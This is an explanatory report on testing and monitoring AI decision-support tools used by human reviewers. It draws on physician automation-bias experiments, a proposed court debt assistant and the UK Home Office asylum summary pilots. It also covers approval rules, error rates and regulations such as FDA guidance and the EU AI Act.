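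An AI system had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on everyone. It helped in the first experiment and did nothing in the second.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
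| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

On average, the physicians followed the labels and came to believe them. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to be moderately effective. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor their views of the system's reliability significantly affected how they used the drug.

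The physicians' own choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would have recovered, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who compared those totals would conclude that the AI was right. To see the mistake, she had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated ones, who recovered equally often in both groups. In the second experiment the totals were the same, but physicians left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that people recovered just as well without the drug.

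The experiments took place in a single session, and the published averages cover all 60 patients, so they don't show whether physicians relied less on the labels toward the end. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease or the drug except what the experiment told them. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been sensible in that position. A physician with a real patient would have a medical history and her own experience to weigh against the label.

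Court attorneys get much less feedback than these physicians did. If an attorney accepts a wrong "Satisfied", the court grants the judgment, and a debtor who never answered the lawsuit is unlikely to point out the mistake. If she wrongly rejects a request, the company that filed it has a strong reason to complain. Over the years she may hear mostly about her mistaken rejections and learn to accept more.

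### Monitoring after deployment

The court therefore has to collect its own evidence about mistakes. Researchers have not yet established which kinds of monitoring work best, but each method below covers something the others do not.

The most direct method is blind double review. Every month, the court draws a random sample of requests, and a second attorney decides them without seeing the tool's findings or the first decision. A third attorney settles any disagreement before the judgment takes effect. The sample has to include cases in which the first attorney agreed with the tool, because reviewing only disagreements would miss errors that the attorney and the tool shared. If the review finds 12 wrong decisions in 200, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 10%. A sample of that size would reveal a sudden collapse in accuracy, but the court would need to pool several months of samples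 to see a gradual decline.

Double review measures assisted work, so it doesn't show whether attorneys are losing skill. To find out, the court can hide the findings in a few cases until the attorney has recorded her own answer. She then sees the findings and can correct herself, so the parties still benefit from the tool. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided work but notes that nobody knows how often to hold them or how small a change they could detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, the court would need about 1,100 independent decisions from before the tool is deployed and as many again later. It can't collect the first set after deployment, because by then the attorneys will have used the tool.

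Seeded errors show whether attorneys still catch wrong findings. The court can put closed cases with invented names into the ordinary queue and block the software from issuing any order in them. Live cases still need the second check described earlier before a decision takes effect. Attorneys should know that the court seeds errors, but not in which cases, and should learn the right answer as soon as they finish each one. That gives them some of the feedback they otherwise lack. With one seeded error per attorney each month, 20 attorneys would face 100 in five months, enough for a rough estimate of how often they accept wrong findings.

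The override rate, the share of findings that reviewers reject, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Suppose the tool is wrong in 50 findings out of 1,000. One attorney rejects those 50, while another accepts them all and rejects 50 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5%. Sánchez warns that a rate near zero may reflect uncritical acceptance, but also an accurate tool, easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may come from alert fatigue as easily as from vigilance. The rate also doesn't account for findings the tool missed, because reviewers have nothing to override. A court should review a sample of cases when the rate changes suddenly, and should not set attorneys a target rate.

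Results from before an update may no longer hold after it, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose the old version was wrong in 50 of 1,000 test findings and the new one is wrong in 40, but 25 of those 40 are mistakes the old version did not make. The court should therefore run each new version on its own set of test cases, much as Clauser proposed for hospitals, and list the new errors as well as the total. It can also run the new version on live cases for a few weeks and record its findings while attorneys continue to see the old ones. A few attorneys should then review cases that contain the new errors before everyone switches.

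Changes to the screen also need testing, even when the model stays the same. If a redesign moves the warning about unreadable pages into a menu, the tool's accuracy won't change, but attorneys may stop noticing blank scans. Repeating the earlier usability tasks with a few attorneys would reveal this within a day.

Language models are harder to monitor because they may change without a formal update. Wang and Baiocchi limit their method to tools that stay fixed during a trial and that recommend a single decision or action. They note that a language model writes free text that depends on what the user asks, and that the model can adapt to the user over time. Two attorneys with the same assistant may in effect be using different tools, so the court should record the findings each attorney saw.

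## What domain experts should see before approving a tool

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the Los Angeles court should use the debt assistant. Domain experts are well placed to judge whether it helps with the work, but they need to know exactly what they are approving and to see evidence for each claim the builders make.

### Defining what they approve

An approval of "the debt assistant" would be too vague. A tool that helps trained attorneys with clean credit card files might mislead a temporary clerk who is reading a badly scanned medical bill. The approval should describe the conditions under which evaluators tested the tool:

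| | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Checking seven requirements in requests for default judgment |
| Users | Research attorneys who have completed the training |
| Cases | Credit card debts bought by a debt buyer, with legible files |
| Version | The model, its instructions and its search settings on a given date |
| Workflow | The attorney sees each finding beside its source and decides within the usual time; nobody screens the findings first |

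If any of these changes, the approval should lapse until someone has tested the change. The version is the hardest to pin down. The British digital rights group Open Rights Group argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that a tool can change even if it never learns from its users, because the supplier may replace the underlying model or someone may edit the instructions.

The description of the tool's intended use also needs to be precise. A summary that "helps caseworkers find their bearings" could remind a caseworker of an interview transcript she has already read, or it could replace reading the transcript. A reminder only has to avoid misleading her, but a replacement has to contain every fact that matters.

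### Who approves, and what they ask

An agency has to approve more than a tool's usefulness. Technical staff check that the tool is secure and reliable, lawyers check that the agency may use it on the data of the people involved, and procurement staff compare prices. Any of them can stop the purchase, but none can do the others' checks. A tool that is secure, lawful and cheap can still make decisions worse.

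The experts who judge whether the tool is useful should not be people who helped build it. An attorney who helped design it can explain it to them but shouldn't vote. The approvers should choose the test cases themselves, withhold the answers from the builders until the final version is ready, and see the raw counts as well as the builders' summary.

Domain experts also need some distance from managers who are under pressure to clear a backlog, because those managers have a strong reason to welcome anything that promises to save time. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports a survey in which 84% of 252 asylum caseworkers thought the quantity of their work was senior managers' first priority.

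Research on what experts want to know about a tool is mostly about medicine. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to learn about the system's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had optimized it for, and its "point of view", much as they would want to know a colleague's habits before asking for a second opinion. The study did not test whether this information improved their decisions.

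For the debt assistant, experts might similarly ask whether it marks doubtful cases "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", what it accepts as proof of a payment, and what it does with a page it can't read. They may not think to ask how often their colleagues accept its mistakes, so evaluators should give them that figure.

### What each claim needs

Builders usually make several claims at once, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence of another.

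| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that does not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Findings are accurate | Rates of wrong and missing findings on the agency's own cases, scored against answers that experts reached without seeing the tool's | A vendor's benchmark score, or users' confidence in the tool |
| Reviewers can check them | Observed sessions in which reviewers trace findings to the source and correct the wrong ones | A link on the screen, or an instruction to check |
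| Decisions improve | A comparison of assisted and unaided reviewers with the same files, checklist and time | The tool's own accuracy, or reviewers' satisfaction |
| Wrong findings are caught | The share of wrong and missing findings that get past reviewers, in a test with enough of both | Interviews about over-reliance, override rates, or a pilot in which someone else removed the errors |
| No group of cases is harmed | Assisted and unaided decisions for each group, with enough cases to reveal a harm that matters | "No significant difference" in a small sample, or a bias test of the tool alone |
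| Time saved is not checking skipped | Total time per case, a record of which sources reviewers opened, and their accuracy when the finding was wrong | Minutes saved, on their own |

A tool doesn't always need to pass every row. Nobody can check a child protection score against a document, yet children in the Colorado trial had fewer injuries when teams could see the score. Good evidence that decisions improve can make up for findings that are hard to check. That evidence is still needed when findings are easy to check, because reviewers may be able to check every one and still decide no better.

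### A rule for the decision

The approvers should agree on what would count as success before they see any results, for the same reason that evaluators pre-register a trial.

Suppose that a tool removes 9 of an attorney's errors and introduces 5 new ones, as in the earlier worked example. If all errors are equally bad, she is better off by 4. But the errors may be of different kinds. The 9 might be sound claims that she would have rejected, which the company could file again, while the 5 are expired debts that someone now has to pay. If an introduced error costs k times as much as a removed one, then:

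net benefit = 9 − 5k

The tool breaks even when k = 9/5 = 1.8. If an introduced error is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a removed one, the tool does net harm. At k = 3, for example, the net harm to the court would equal that of 6 errors of the kind the tool removes. Any tool's break-even point is the number of errors it removes divided by the number it introduces.

Attorneys can describe the harm each kind of error does, but weighing a debtor's loss against a creditor's is a policy question. The court's leadership should choose k, preferably after hearing from people who represent each side. If the tool is mainly meant to save time, the leadership should also set the non-inferiority margin.

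The break-even point is only an estimate. With 14 changed answers, of which 9 were improvements, it could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.8. A larger test narrows the range:

| Errors removed and introduced | Break-even point (95% interval) | Decision if k = 1.5 | Decision if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 5 | 1.8 (0.5 to 6.8) | Test further | Test further |
| 90 and 50 | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.6) | Test further | Refuse |
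| 900 and 500 | 1.8 (1.6 to 2.0) | Approve | Refuse |

The court approves if the whole interval lies above its chosen k and refuses if the whole interval lies below. If k falls inside the interval, the test was too small to decide. (These intervals treat every changed answer as independent. With only a few reviewers, the true ranges are wider.)

A tool can improve results overall and still cause a few severe errors, which hurt different people from the ones it helped. The court may therefore want a separate limit on such errors. For example, it could refuse any tool that leads attorneys to approve more than 1 in 100 expired debts that they would otherwise have caught.

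A small test can't show that a tool meets such a limit. If an error never occurs in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. After 30 expired debts with no such error, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the court would need about 300 expired debts with no such error, which calls for a sample enriched with expired debts.

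The court can also approve the tool for restricted use. It might allow the tool for addresses but not payment dates, or only for attorneys who have done the work unaided for a year. Each restriction needs its own evidence, from subgroups that evaluators chose before testing began.

If the court chooses "test further" but wants to start using the tool while it learns more, it can first give the tool to a randomly chosen half of the attorneys. It should not give the tool to everyone and evaluate it later, because there would then be no attorneys working without it for comparison.

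### The British asylum pilots

The British asylum summaries are a useful case for the table because the government published an evaluation and then put the tool into general use. The Home Office ran two eight-week pilots in 2024, in two offices that happened to be available:

| | Caseworkers with summaries | Caseworkers without |
|---|---|---|
| May to June | 60 | 15 |
| September to October | 45 | 15 |
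| Cases logged in both | 334 | 95 |

Specialists removed 9% of the summaries before caseworkers saw them. That removal rate is evidence about accuracy, and more than many agencies collect. But the evaluation leaves out what counted as a failure, whether the specialists agreed with one another, and how serious the errors were.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers left out references to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, so checking one doubtful sentence could take a while.

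Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers timed themselves, and the evaluation gives no margin of error. With only 15 people in each comparison group, a few slow readers could account for much of the difference. The evaluation also doesn't report whether the Home Office assigned people to the groups at random.

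It is also unclear what people stopped doing in those 23 minutes. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That worry is reasonable, but a caseworker who returns to a case after some weeks may need only a reminder of what she has already read, and interviewees did describe the summary as a refresher. The Home Office could have distinguished these two uses by recording which pages people opened.

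**Decision quality.** Home Office staff reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups, and a similar proportion passed in each. The evaluation concludes that the tool did not affect quality, but it omits the number of decisions checked and the proportion that passed. Even if staff had checked all 429 logged cases and about half had passed, the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points. A smaller sample could have missed a decline larger than that.

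The measure has problems. Staff recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system, which scores decisions from 1 (high quality) to 5 (fail). Tuckett found that 51% of routinely sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year that included the pilots. When senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' assessments of decisions that year, they found only 28% satisfactory. For a later period, inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. An unreliable measure tends to make two groups look alike even when they differ.

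The Home Office explored over-reliance in 11 interviews with caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced a decision. People can't report an influence they didn't notice, and these caseworkers never saw the summaries that specialists had judged flawed.

Experts should see results for different groups of cases. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that it had too few cases to test other characteristics fully. Open Rights Group points out that the Home Office also did not report whether the flawed summaries were concentrated in particular nationalities, languages or complex cases.

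The survey adds little evidence. After the first pilot, 26 of the 60 users replied (43%), and after the second only 6 of 45 did (13%), so the Home Office left out the second survey. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were apparently 6 of the 26 people. The survey found that 42% said the tool gave them the right *amount* of information, but Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports that fewer than half of users said it gave them the correct information.

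The result under the rule above would be "test further". The Home Office's own evaluation similarly recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again on a larger scale afterwards.

### From the pilot to general use

The summaries became operational on April 27, 2026, and went to all asylum caseworkers. This changed two of the conditions under which the Home Office had tested them.

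The first was the workflow. In the pilots, specialists screened the tool's summaries before they reached caseworkers. In April, a member of Parliament asked how the department would now keep flawed summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his answer, published on Parallel Parliament, the minister said that caseworkers must read all the evidence, that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions, and that the department was setting up ongoing evaluation and a way to report errors. He did not mention any screening.

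The users had changed too. Tuckett reports that 882 caseworkers left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job. Many of the caseworkers who received the tool in 2026 had probably never taken part in a pilot or done the job for long without AI.

Home Office experts later checked a sample of 203 live summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. A second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed. If we count only those 30 as failures, the rate is 15%, still higher than the 9% in the pilots. But the experts may have used a different standard, so we can't be sure the tool has become worse.

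That standard may also be too lenient about omissions. According to a Home Office reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency. The form also scores relevance, including whether the most important facts are missing, but a low relevance score does not by itself fail a summary. An expert could still judge such a summary "not useful", but the form does not require her to.

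If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the sample is large enough to put the first-review failure rate between about 17% and 28%, whether the total is 20,000 or 70,000. It is too small to compare nationalities or languages. Critics have emphasized that the sample was only about 0.3% of the total, but that percentage matters less than it seems. It also depends on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not said how many summaries it produced.

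### The critics' case and the department's reply

In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), Open Rights Group calls for the Home Office to suspend the tool, and for an independent audit of its accuracy in live use and an inspection by Tuckett's office. The group objects that the department doesn't tell applicants about the AI and won't publish the instructions given to the model. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers have no duty to check a summary against the transcript, so the quality of oversight depends on each caseworker.

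In Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), three barristers criticize the lack of an adequate assessment of how the tools affect decision-making. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they think the Home Office may have a heightened duty to investigate before it deploys such tools. That would mean examining their accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination, and whether a non-AI alternative could save as much time. This list is close to the table of claims above. But the opinion is advice commissioned by a campaign group, and no court has ruled on it.

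The Home Office replies that the summary is an aid that cannot decide a claim, and that caseworkers still have to read everything. According to Parallel Parliament, it told Parliament that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed its methods. It also says it completed equality assessments, but the critics complain that it never published them. Illingworth reports that the department plans no independent audit because the tools are still in "early deployment and iteration".

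This reply depends mostly on the duty to read all the evidence. If caseworkers read every transcript in full, an omission in the summary should do limited harm, although it may still affect what they notice. But the duty alone doesn't show that caseworkers follow it. About a quarter of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey said they regularly met their targets, which gives the others a reason to save time. Inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with it.

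The critics have not shown that the summaries led to wrong decisions. According to Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group calculated that monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same months of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. These figures cast doubt on any claim that the tool has sped up the whole system, but they don't show that it slowed anything down, because staffing, targets and the mix of cases may also have changed.

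An experiment could settle much of the dispute, and the Home Office may already have the material. The summaries that specialists removed or failed contain the kind of errors caseworkers now have to catch. The department could give one group of caseworkers closed cases with these summaries and another group the same transcripts with no summary, under normal time limits. It would mix in plenty of sound summaries so that caseworkers did not expect errors. If the first group overlooked no more important facts than the second, the department would have good evidence for its position.

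### What regulations and guidelines ask for

Three sets of rules and guidance come up often, but none requires proof that reviewers decide better with the tool, so an agency can't assume that a regulator has already done this testing.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI decision support with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022, with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The items cover the system's intended use, users and version, as well as errors, usability and how often users disagreed with the AI. An asylum office could use the list. But the guideline is voluntary and covers only what researchers should report, so a study could meet every item and still find that the tool made doctors perform worse.

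In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The current version, dated January 6, 2026, replaces one from 2022. Congress set four criteria for the exemption. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Under the fourth criterion, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on that recommendation.

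This criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a company doesn't have to show that they review the basis in practice or that they catch errors when they do.

Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's new guidance covers automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns about automation bias and regulates software for urgent decisions. The FDA may have dropped the discussion in one place and kept it in another, since the first article describes the test for whether software merely supports a clinician and the second discusses the need for independent review.

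For software that remains a medical device, the FDA can ask for more, and it generally requires a study with the intended users if a clinician has to interpret the output. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring the evidence a court would want.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. These include many tools that help authorities examine asylum claims or decide who gets public benefits, and many that help judges research facts and law. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A developer could meet all these requirements without comparing decisions made with the system to decisions made without it.

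The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision. The developer of a summarization tool might claim this exemption. As in the British dispute, the question would then be whether a summary influences the person who reads it.

The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to AI used in areas such as courts, benefits and asylum, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They do not bind the Home Office, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

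A court or agency that wants proof that a tool improves its decisions has to demand it in its contract with the supplier. The contract should give it the right to test the tool on its own files, keep a record of every finding its reviewers see, and receive notice before the supplier changes the model.
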